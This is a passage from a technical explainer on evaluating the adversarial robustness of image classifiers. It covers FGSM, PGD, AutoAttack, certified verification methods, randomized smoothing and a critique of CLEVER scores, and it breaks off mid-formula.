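The MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on FGSM examples in 2014 also leaked labels, but for only 79 of 10,000 images at ε = 0.3. The attack caused far more errors than the leak prevented, which explains why nobody noticed the leak at the time.

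### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on FGSM examples remained attractive because it takes much less computation than training on PGD examples. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, found that it could work well but could also fail abruptly. In this failure, which they called catastrophic overfitting, a fairly robust network loses all its robustness to PGD within a few passes over the training data.

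In their main experiment, they trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, making the training examples in several ways. They tested it against a strong version of PGD, which took 50 steps of 2/255 from each of ten random starting points.

| How they made the training examples | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12 |
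| The same, stopping before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 | 8 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12 |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 | 69 |

The two networks that collapsed have good clean accuracy, so ordinary testing would not reveal the problem, and FGSM testing would be even more misleading. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a similar network through training and saw it collapse at around the 23rd pass over the data. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Such networks typically have clean accuracy of around 85%, so the FGSM gap would be close to zero for a model with no robustness.

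Andriushchenko and Flammarion also compared the gradient at each image with the gradient at a random point inside the ε-box around it, using the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of 1 means the gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. The average cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one pass over the data. After the collapse, the gradient at the image was almost useless for predicting the gradient a short distance away, so a single step along it could not reliably find the worst change.

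This can happen even in a network with one layer and four filters. Researchers traced the collapse in such a network to a single filter that had become an edge detector, which amplifies small noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not identify the filters responsible in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues thought random starting points helped by making the training examples more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that they help mainly by making the average change smaller, which keeps the straight-line approximation more accurate. Their evidence is strong. When they stopped training before any collapse, FGSM with a shorter step of 7/255 and no randomness was almost as robust under PGD as the random version (45.35% against 45.60%). The random start also only postponed the problem, since networks trained with it still fell to 0% at a budget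 of 10/255.

*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse with a one-step attack other than FGSM, and describes it as overfitting to the weaker attack used in training.

In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) ran FGSM at many budgets on a collapsed network trained only at 8/255. Its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255 but was unexpectedly high at 6/255, much like the margin that dips below zero and recovers. The network would have looked excellent if tested only at its training budget, but a full FGSM curve would have revealed the collapse. A model trained on FGSM examples should therefore never be tested with FGSM alone.

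### PGD and AutoAttack

PGD became the standard attack after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) used it for adversarial training. For an ℓ∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Start at the original input or at a random point within ε of it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
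4. Clip any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value, and any pixel outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points, and count the input as broken if any attempt succeeds.

PGD recomputes the gradient at each step, so it can follow a curved loss. The test that Wong and colleagues used needs up to 500 gradients per image, while FGSM needs one.

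PGD has its own weaknesses, since its results depend on the step size and the usual cross-entropy loss can saturate. Croce and Hein built Auto-PGD (APGD), a version that removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. In a run of 100 steps, these checks come after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and then more often. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stopped improving, APGD halves the step and continues from the best point found so far.

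To deal with saturation, they introduced a separate loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. In its basic form, it divides the margin over the runner-up by the difference between the highest and third-highest logits, then reverses the sign. For the logits 4.1, 3.6 and 0.2, the result is −0.5/3.9, or about −0.13. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 does not change the result.

AutoAttack combines four attacks with fixed settings, so the evaluator has nothing to tune:

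1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps.
2. APGD with a targeted version of the new loss takes 100 steps towards each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes.
3. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change that flips the answer, tries the same number of target classes.
4. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

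An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly and all four attacks fail. Results for four of the CIFAR-10 models that Croce and Hein tested, at budgets of 0.031 or 8/255, show why one attack is not enough. Each row gives the defence's lead author, and all figures are percentages.

| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
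|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Atzmon | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Pang | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Xiao | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

The gradient attacks agree closely on Madry's model, which was trained on PGD examples. On Pang's model, changing the attack's loss function lowers accuracy from 89% to zero. On Xiao's model, FAB fails on every image, and random search works better than any of the gradient attacks.

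Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 models without random components, and in all but one case it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight of them. AutoAttack has since become the usual benchmark. New papers still report FGSM results, but typically alongside those of stronger attacks. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, also reports PGD and AutoAttack.

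### Where robust accuracy stands

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. The figures that *VanillaBench* compiled from it in July 2026 were:

| Dataset and budget | Models | Mean clean accuracy (%) | Mean robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 53.44 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 76.36 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 32.12 |
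| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 46.69 |

The best CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ had a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, up from a best robust accuracy of 59.53% in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests. This is real progress, but AutoAttack still makes the leading model misclassify about a fifth of the small images it would otherwise get right, changing each pixel value by at most eight grey levels. The newest of the 98 ranked models dates from 2024, so the ranking doesn't reflect later progress.

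Sources differ even on which model ranks first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists a different model first on CIFAR-10, though one with the same underlying architecture. It also tests on a quarter of the images and leaves out FAB, and its accuracies are about half a percentage point higher than the leaderboard's. Small differences between papers may therefore come from the test procedure rather than the models.

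These accuracies are still upper bounds, since a better attack could lower any of them. The leaderboard's maintainers invite results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence, partly because new defences could overfit to AutoAttack.

### Checks an evaluator can run

Athalye and colleagues list several signs of gradient masking, and each suggests a simple check:

- Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks. If accuracy is lower under FGSM than under PGD, PGD has probably become stuck or has poor settings.
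- Attacks with full access to the model should beat black-box attacks, because an attacker with full access can do everything that a black-box attacker can. Xiao's model fails this check.
- Success should rise with ε. The detector of AI-generated images failed this check under FGSM, since its accuracy went up as the budget grew.
- Success should reach 100% at a large enough ε. With pixels between 0 and 1, a budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other. If PGD still fails on some images, the fault is in the attack.
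- Random search should not beat gradient attacks. An evaluator can try 100,000 or more random changes within the budget on a few images. If these find adversarial examples where PGD finds none, the gradients are misleading.

The checks on large budgets work better with PGD than with FGSM, because FGSM takes a single full-length step that can overshoot even on an ordinary network. A failed check shows that the measurement is wrong, but not how robust the model is. Passing every check is reassuring, but Athalye and colleagues warn that the checks may not detect every case of gradient masking.

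Two more checks need very little computation. Counting the zeros in the input gradients reveals saturation, and repeating the attack after dividing the logits by 10, 100 and 1,000 shows whether saturation affects the result. To detect the start of catastrophic overfitting during training, Wong and colleagues ran a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images after each pass over the data and looked for a sudden drop in accuracy under the attack.

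FGSM is still useful as a first test, since a large gap exposes a vulnerable classifier with one gradient computation per input. It can also help to test black-box attacks, because its examples often fool other models. When Kurakin and colleagues tried successful attacks on one Inception v3 network against another, 56% of the FGSM examples also fooled the second network, compared with 46% for a basic iterative attack. But a small FGSM gap doesn't show that the classifier is robust, so the evaluator must also run PGD or AutoAttack to look for failures that FGSM missed.

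## How a safe radius can be proved

Unlike failed attacks, a certificate can rule out a small harmful change. The simplest proof uses only the margin and a limit on how fast the margin can fall. CLEVER uses the formula from this proof but replaces the limit with an estimate.

### The Lipschitz margin bound

Let g(x) be the margin over one rival class at the input x. Suppose that between any two points within a distance R of x, the margin changes by at most L times the distance between them. The smallest L for which this holds is the local Lipschitz constant. Then for any change δ no larger than R,

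g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L‖δ‖,

where ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The right-hand side stays above zero as long as ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L, so the rival class cannot overtake the predicted class under any change smaller than

min(g(x)/L, R).

With several rivals, the same argument gives a radius for each one, and the smallest radius is safe against all of them. A rival with a lower score can set this limit even when another is closer to the predicted class. In the earlier example, the classifier predicted "cat" with a margin of 0.5 over "dog" and 3.9 over "truck". If L is 2 for the "dog" margin and 30 for the "truck" margin, and R is large enough not to matter, the radii are 0.25 for "dog" and 0.13 for "truck", so "truck" sets the limit.

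Hein and Andriushchenko proved this bound in 2017 for classifiers whose outputs vary smoothly with the input. Weng and colleagues gave a shorter proof and extended the bound to networks built from ReLUs, units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. A ReLU has no gradient at zero, so Weng and colleagues used the slope in each direction away from a point, which exists even there.

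The bound can't exceed R because L describes the margin only within that distance. A larger region may contain steeper slopes, so L can only stay the same or grow as R grows. Take the curved margin from the previous section, m(s) = (s − 2)(s − 6)/12, which starts at 1 and first reaches zero after a move of s = 2 grey levels along one line. Allowing movement in both directions along the line gives these bounds:

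| R | L | 1/L | Proved radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 1.16 | 0.86 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 3.00 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

With the best choice of R, we can prove that changes under 1.16 grey levels along this line are harmless. The true limit is 2, so the bound is correct but conservative.

A certificate needs a limit on the margin's slope everywhere in the region, not just at the image. If the margin at distance s from the image is 1 − 0.1s − 0.2s², its slope at the image is only −0.1, which suggests a safe distance of 10. But the margin steepens and reaches zero at s = 2. A sample of gradients can't supply the limit, because it may miss the steepest point.

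Multiplying every logit by 1,000, which can defeat attacks on the cross-entropy loss, multiplies both g and L by 1,000 and leaves g/L unchanged.

### Matching the norms

*Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews the mathematics behind these constants. For a smooth function on a ball, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant equals the largest ℓ2 norm of the gradient in the ball. More generally, if ℓp measures the change in the input, its dual norm ℓq measures the gradient, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

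Suppose the margin is 1.2 and its gradient is (−3, 4) everywhere. The safe radii are:

| Norm of the change | Norm of the gradient | Safe radius | Change that brings the margin to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | ℓ2: √(9 + 16) = 5 | 1.2/5 = 0.24 | (0.144, −0.192) |
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1: 3 + 4 = 7 | 1.2/7 ≈ 0.17 | (0.171, −0.171) |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞: 4 | 1.2/4 = 0.30 | (0, −0.30) |

The last column gives the reason for each pairing. Under ℓ∞, the attacker can move both features by the full amount, so the gradient's ℓ1 norm adds the absolute values of both slopes. Under ℓ1, the full amount limits the two movements combined, so the attacker does best to move only the steeper feature, and the gradient's ℓ∞ norm is the absolute value of that feature's slope.

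With only two classes, the change in the ℓ∞ row is exactly an FGSM step. FGSM raises the first feature and lowers the second, which reduces the margin by 7ε, so the attack succeeds once ε exceeds 1.2/7. The proof guarantees that no smaller perturbation can succeed. For a linear margin, the upper bound that FGSM gives on the safe radius therefore equals the Lipschitz lower bound. The two can differ only when the margin is nonlinear, because FGSM uses the gradient at one point, while the Lipschitz bound uses the largest gradient norm in the whole region.

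### Why the steepest slope is hard to find

A ReLU network consists of linear pieces. Each piece corresponds to one pattern of units that are on (passing their input through) or off (outputting zero), and has its own gradient. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns, though most may never occur. Finding the exact local Lipschitz constant means finding the steepest gradient among all the pieces that reach into the ball. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025) note in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard.

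Any proven upper limit on L is enough for a valid certificate, since too large an L only makes the radius smaller. The oldest way to get one is to compute a constant for each layer and multiply the constants, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013. The result is always valid, because two functions applied in sequence can't stretch a distance by more than the product of their separate constants. But it is usually far too large, because the product ignores that one layer may shrink the directions the previous layer stretched. Suppose one layer multiplies the first feature by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer multiplies the first by 0.1 and the second by 10. Each layer has an ℓ2 constant of 10, so the product is 100. Together the layers return the original input, so the true constant is 1, and the certified radius is 100 times smaller than it could be.

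Errors in the individual constants also multiply. Luo and colleagues show that the constant for the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, is 1/4, while earlier work had reported 1. The larger value still gives a valid bound, but in a network with ten sigmoid layers it would make the product about a million times too large.

One solution is to design the network so that the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants stays small. If every layer is either an orthogonal matrix, which preserves ℓ2 distances, or an activation function with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the whole network has a constant of at most 1. The difference between two logits can then change by at most √2 times the size of the input change. A margin of 0.5 therefore guarantees an ℓ2 radius of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, with no further computation. The method doesn't apply to networks built without these constraints.

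Xu and Sivaranjani instead compute tighter limits for ordinary feedforward networks. An earlier method, LipSDP, used the fact that an activation function's slope stays within a known range, but it required solving one large optimisation problem, and the computation needed rose steeply with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani split this into a sequence of small problems, one per layer, so the computation grows only in proportion to depth. They also use the size of the ball to narrow the range of slopes at each unit. For example, the slope of the tanh activation function can be anywhere between 0 and 1, but if the unit's input stays between 1 and 2, the slope stays between about 0.07 and 0.42.

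Their results are strict upper bounds on the local ℓ2 constant, and in small balls they come close to the norm of the gradient at the centre. Estimates made with automatic differentiation, the standard way software computes gradients, are not guaranteed to be upper bounds. Papers don't always distinguish such estimates from bounds. Han and Kim (2025), in *Lipschitz-Aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness*, list CLEVER among methods that compute upper bounds on the local constant, although they also correctly describe it as an estimate from random gradients.

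### Linear relaxation

A verifier can also bound the margin directly, without first finding a Lipschitz constant. Given a box of allowed inputs, it computes a range for the input of every ReLU. A ReLU whose input is always positive passes it on unchanged, and one whose input is always negative outputs zero. Both cases are linear, so neither needs an approximation. Unstable ReLUs, whose input can be positive or negative, are harder to handle.

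Linear relaxation encloses the bent graph of each unstable ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input ranges from a negative value l to a positive value u, the upper line joins the two ends of the graph and has slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin with any slope from 0 to 1. The verifier combines the lines from all the layers into a single linear function that is never above the true margin. The lowest value of this function over the box is easy to find, as it was for the toy classifier. If that value is positive, every input in the box gets the same answer.

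An artificial example shows where this loses accuracy. Let x range from −1 to 1, let two units a and b both compute ReLU(x), and let the margin be 0.4 + a − b. Because a and b always cancel, the margin is 0.4 everywhere and the classifier is safe.

- **Ranges only:** a is at least 0 and b is at most 1, so the margin is at least −0.6. This proves nothing.
- **Straight lines:** a is at least 0.5x and b is at most 0.5x + 0.5, so the margin is at least −0.1. This is closer, but still proves nothing.
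- **Two cases:** when x is negative, a and b are both 0, and when x is positive, they both equal x. The margin is 0.4 in each case, which proves that the classifier is safe.

The first calculation ignores the relationship between a and b. The straight lines keep part of it, and the two cases keep all of it.

The slope of the lower line also affects the bound. With a slope of 0 or 1 instead of 0.5, the second calculation would also give −0.6. Fast-Lin, a method from 2018, gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one. CROWN, from the same year, chooses the slope separately for each unit and also handles smooth activation functions. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes by gradient ascent to raise the final bound. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor choice can weaken the certificate but can't make it false.

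A positive result guarantees that no change in the box produces an adversarial example for that one input in the original network. A negative result is inconclusive, because the network may have an adversarial example there or the lines may be too loose to rule one out.

Two networks can therefore be equally robust and still receive different certificates. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more unstable units and is harder to verify. A smaller certificate may then reflect only how the network is written.

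A network can also be modified to make it easier to verify. Han and Kim replace the ReLUs that cause the largest approximation errors with linear functions, which need no relaxation, and then retrain the network. They report better certified robustness, even without training aimed at certification. Unlike Relusplitter, their method changes the function the network computes, so the gain may come partly from greater robustness and partly from easier verification.

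### Exact verification

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases. The verifier first tries a linear relaxation. If that is inconclusive, it picks an unstable ReLU and creates two smaller problems, one with the unit on and one with it off. The unit is linear in each, so the bounds become tighter. The verifier keeps splitting the cases it can't settle until it has proved them all or found a counterexample, an input in the box that breaks the property.

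Thirty unstable units could produce over a billion cases, though the relaxation usually settles many of these cases early. Han and Kim point out that the number of unstable units mainly limits these verifiers on large networks.

The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines the adjustable slopes of α-CROWN with branch and bound. The β part carries the information from each split, such as whether a unit is on, into the bounds for the rest of the network. Most of this work runs in parallel on graphics processors. For smaller networks, the verifier can also use a general-purpose solver on a mixed-integer program, with a binary variable for each unstable ReLU.

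Like linear relaxation, exact verification covers the original network, but given unlimited time it would always reach a definite answer. Each answer applies to a single perturbation budget, so an evaluator can search for the minimum adversarial distance by repeating the test at different budgets. If the verifier proves safety at 4/255 and finds a counterexample at 6/255, the minimum distance lies between them, and a test at 5/255 halves the gap. If the verifier reaches a time limit at one of these budgets, the evaluator is left with a range instead of an exact distance.

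### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used a different approach that avoids analysing the inside of the network. They make many copies of the input, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature of each copy, run the network on each one, and return the most common answer. This procedure is a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, and the certificate applies to it.

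Suppose the network answers "cat" on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, where p is more than half. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a normal distribution below it. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, it is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.32.

The proof assumes the worst possible network. Moving the input moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, and some copies may leave the region that the network labels "cat". Among all regions that hold 90% of the cloud, the one that loses copies fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the movement. This boundary lies 1.28σ, or 0.32, from the original input. When the input reaches it, exactly half of the copies are still on the "cat" side. Any other region that started with 90% of the cloud still holds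 at least half, so "cat" keeps its majority up to that distance.

Nobody can test every noisy copy, so an evaluator computes a lower limit on p from a sample and accepts a small chance that the limit is wrong. If the network labels all 1,000 sampled copies "cat" and the evaluator accepts a 0.1% chance of error, p is at least 0.993 and the radius is 0.62. If it labels all of 100,000 copies "cat", the radius is still only 0.95. This certificate has a stated probability of error, depends only on counting answers, and holds for any network. A CLEVER score also comes from random samples, but it has no stated probability of error.

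Smoothing scales well because it needs only the network's outputs. But every prediction requires many runs of the network, and the guarantee doesn't cover the original network used without the noise. A larger σ can give larger radii, but only if the network still classifies the noisier images correctly.

The radius is also measured in ℓ2, so it is small in ℓ∞ terms. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixel values between 0 and 1, the radius of 0.32 covers all ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.32/55 = 0.006, or 1.5 grey levels.

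### What verifiers could handle by 2026

The annual VNN-COMP competition runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025), and eleven entered in 2026. That year's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. Many of these problems involve small networks or properties other than adversarial robustness, so the total is little evidence of how well verifiers work on image classifiers.

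Six convolutional networks that Kaulen trained specifically to be easy to certify are a better guide. Kaulen describes them as state of the art, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The budgets are measured in the ℓ∞ norm, and TinyImageNet contains 64-by-64 photographs in 200 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Timeouts (%) |
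|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.54 | 66.04 | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37 | 60.28 | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.19 | 35.49 | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74 | 34.60 | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.21 | 27.81 | 2.36 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89 | 28.35 | 4.01 |

Certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe, is a lower bound on robust accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the best certified accuracy here is 35.49%, from a network that misclassifies more than 40% of clean images. The leading model on *RobustBench* reached 75.28% under AutoAttack at the same budget, but that figure is not proved.

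The timeouts can also make a comparison inconclusive. At 2/255, the standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. But if every image that timed out is safe, robust accuracy would be 72.6% for the standard network and 74.6% for the wide one, so the results don't establish which is more robust. Across all six networks, 2,994 of the 60,000 runs timed out, using nearly 35 days of computing time.

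Results on larger or more complex networks are less complete:

- **Residual networks:** on two CIFAR-100 networks with up to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 images, with 127 proofs and 33 counterexamples. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses PGD and linear relaxation but never splits cases, found the same number of counterexamples and no proofs. The designers of the test had already removed images that plain CROWN could verify, so all the proofs required more than a basic relaxation.
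- **Vision transformers:** on two networks with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 images safe at 1/255. ViT-B, the transformer in the plant-disease study, is about a thousand times larger.
- **VGG-16:** α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of this ImageNet classifier, which has 138 million parameters. But some of the properties allow changes to only a single pixel, so this is not comparable with a certified accuracy over a whole test set.

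Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 vision-transformer images were safe. But the test's designers had removed nearly every image with a known adversarial example, so a faulty tool that always returned "safe" would have had the same result. Ladner and colleagues warn that the test may not expose such faults.

A certificate can be wrong because of rounding or bugs in the software that produces it. Most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, which can matter when a margin is very close to zero. The organisers penalised NeuralSAT, which came fourth, for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. They penalised α,β-CROWN for one such answer, in a set of problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples. In the long term, they want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check.

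One entrant, SobolBox, searches sampled inputs for a violation and reports "safe" if it finds none. Its author describes these answers as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they can be wrong even if the software works perfectly. The organisers penalised two of SobolBox's answers on a set of 21 problems about image generators.

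## How a CLEVER score is computed

Weng and colleagues compute a CLEVER score by estimating the steepest slope from random samples and using it in the Lipschitz margin bound. CLEVER stands for Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness, where "Cross" refers to the margin between two classes.

### The steps

For one input and one rival class, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Choose a norm for the change and a radius R.
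2. Draw 1,024 points at random from the ball of radius R around the input, with every part of the ball equally likely.
3. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin over the rival class and take its size in the dual norm.
4. Keep the largest of the 1,024 sizes and discard the rest.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 500 of these maxima.
6. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper limit, to the 500 maxima. The fitted upper limit, or end-point, is the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant.
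7. Divide the margin at the original input by the end-point. If the result is larger than R, report R instead.

Weng and colleagues give these batch numbers and R = 5 as their settings for every experiment. Each score therefore uses 512,000 gradients.

Suppose the margin is 1.2, the largest sampled gradient has size 5.7 and the fitted end-point is 6.0. The score is 1.2/6.0 = 0.20. Dividing by 5.7 instead would give 0.21. The end-point can't be lower than the largest sampled gradient size, so fitting the curve never gives a higher score than dividing by that size would.

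This is the targeted score, for a change to one particular class. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all the other classes, so it requires nine runs of the algorithm for a ten-class dataset and would require 999 for ImageNet. For ImageNet, Weng and colleagues computed only targeted scores, for a random class, the least likely class and the runner-up. The runner-up is usually the easiest class to reach, but not always, as the "truck" example showed.

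Wood and Zhang's 1996 method also fits an extreme value distribution, but to the slopes between pairs of sampled points. This works badly with thousands of features because the line between two random points is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. For a linear margin on CIFAR-10, the measured slope is typically around 1/55 of the steepest one. CLEVER avoids this problem by measuring the whole gradient. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with random target classes, Wood and Zhang's method gave an average ℓ2 radius of 2.50, compared with 0.146 for CLEVER.

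### Fitting a curve to the maxima

The largest sampled gradient is usually smaller than the true maximum, which makes the score too high. Weng and colleagues try to correct for this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

Its central result is the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. Take the largest of n independent draws from the same distribution, then shift and rescale it by amounts that depend on n. Suppose the result settles into a limiting distribution as n grows, and suppose this limit is non-degenerate, meaning that it doesn't put all its probability on a single value. Then the limit must belong to one of three families. Gumbel and Fréchet distributions have no upper limit, while reverse Weibull distributions do. Under a reverse Weibull distribution, the probability that a maximum is at most y is

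exp(−((a − y)/b)ᶜ) for y below a,

and 1 for larger y. Here a is the end-point, b sets how far below it the maxima typically fall, and c sets the shape of the curve.

The fit works very well in easy cases. If gradient sizes are uniformly distributed between 2 and 6, the largest of 1,024 is on average about 0.004 below 6. The 500 maxima closely follow a reverse Weibull curve with c = 1, and the fit recovers the end-point almost exactly.

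A bounded variable can have a Gumbel limit, which contradicts Weng and colleagues' argument that the limit must have a finite end-point and be reverse Weibull because a margin with a finite Lipschitz constant has bounded gradients. For example, take a variable between 0 and 1 that exceeds y with probability exp(−y/(1 − y)). Its upper bound is 1, but values close to 1 are extremely rare. The largest of 1,024 draws is typically about 0.87, and the largest of 512,000 is about 0.93. Reaching 0.99 would take about 10⁴³ draws. A reverse Weibull curve fitted to these maxima still has an end-point, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it at 1.

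### ReLU networks

The theorem's premises fail more directly for ReLU networks. Because these consist of finitely many linear pieces, the gradient's size can take only finitely many values. Weng and colleagues prove this for networks with one hidden layer. Their theorem describes the cumulative distribution as piecewise linear, but their proof derives a piecewise constant one, which is correct. With U hidden units and d input features, the number of pieces is at most

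C(U, 0) + C(U, 1) + … + C(U, d),

where C(U, i) is the number of ways to choose i units from U. Three units and two features give at most seven pieces.

If the steepest piece fills a thousandth of the ball, a batch of 1,024 points misses it 36% of the time, but a batch of 10,000 almost never does. As the batches grow, their maximums all become the same number, so the limit is degenerate and the theorem doesn't apply. This matters little here because the sampled maximum is already correct.

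The estimate can fail when a steep piece is very small. If the piece fills a billionth of the ball, the chance that any of 512,000 samples lands in it is only about 0.05%. If none does, the maxima come from other pieces and don't show how steep the missed one is. An attacker can still follow the gradient into that piece.

A large network may have so many pieces that its gradient sizes are almost continuous over the sampled range. A smooth curve could then approximate them well, even though the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

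### What the goodness-of-fit test shows

To check the approximation, Weng and colleagues ran a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the fitted cumulative curve and the data. They counted a fit as good if the p-value was above 0.05. The share of good fits ranged from 93.3% to 100% across 11 networks, three kinds of target and two norms. The lowest share was for an MNIST network with bounded ReLUs, whose outputs cannot exceed a fixed value.

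These rates are suspiciously high. Even if the maxima came from a reverse Weibull distribution known in advance, about 5% of the tests should fail by chance. Yet 40 of the 66 reported rates are exactly 100%.

The published code, Weng and Zhang's *clever.py*, suggests why. It fits the curve from seven starting shapes, tests each fit on the same maxima that produced it, and keeps the fit with the highest p-value. A curve fitted to data lies closer to the data than a curve chosen beforehand, so the usual p-values are too high. If even the best p-value is below 0.001, the code discards the curve and uses the largest sample.

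Even a stricter test would not show that the end-point is right, because the test compares the curve with the maxima and the end-point lies above all of them. Two curves can be almost identical over the sampled range and have very different end-points.

A small penalty in the fitting code also tends to raise scores slightly. Weng and Zhang added it because the fit sometimes produced very large parameters. They describe it in a comment as a penalty on the shape c, but the code seems to apply it to b, because SciPy, the fitting library, lists the parameters in the order shape, location, scale. Penalising b pulls the end-point towards the data, which lowers the Lipschitz estimate and raises the score. Because the penalty is small, this probably matters only when the data barely determine the end-point.

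### Where the sampled points lie

In a d-dimensional ball of radius R, the share of the volume within 0.99R of the center is 0.99ᵈ. This is 98% for a flat disc, but only 0.04% for MNIST's 784 dimensions and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ for CIFAR-10's 3,072. If CLEVER drew 512,000 uniform samples from such a ball around a CIFAR-10 image, almost certainly all of them would be more than 0.99R from the image, so it would measure gradients only at a distance of about R.

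An ℓ2 radius of 5 is large for CIFAR-10. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 features, changes each by about 0.09, or 23 grey levels, which makes the picture visibly noisy. Carlini and Wagner's attack fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network at an average distance of 0.195, so uniform samples at R = 5 lie about 25 times as far from the image as the adversarial examples do. In an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 features, a perturbation of the same size changes each feature by only about three grey levels.

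Unlike the true local Lipschitz constant, the sampled estimate can shrink as R increases. Suppose a margin of 1 falls with a slope of 4 in some direction near the image, and the gradient has size 1 everywhere more than 0.5 away. The predicted class then changes at a distance of 0.25. With R = 5, every sample falls in the outer region, so the estimated constant is 1 and the score is 1.0, four times the actual distance. If the steep region were far from the image, a large R would make the score too low, which is a safer error but could make a robust network look weak.

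A small R excludes gradients far from the input, but the score can't exceed R. The Lipschitz bound is best when R equals the radius it proves, but the evaluator doesn't know that radius in advance. Computing the score at several values of R would at least show how much it depends on R.

High dimensions cause another problem, because random points rarely lie in the direction that matters. Let u be the distance moved in one particular direction, and let the margin be

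5 − u − u²/10.

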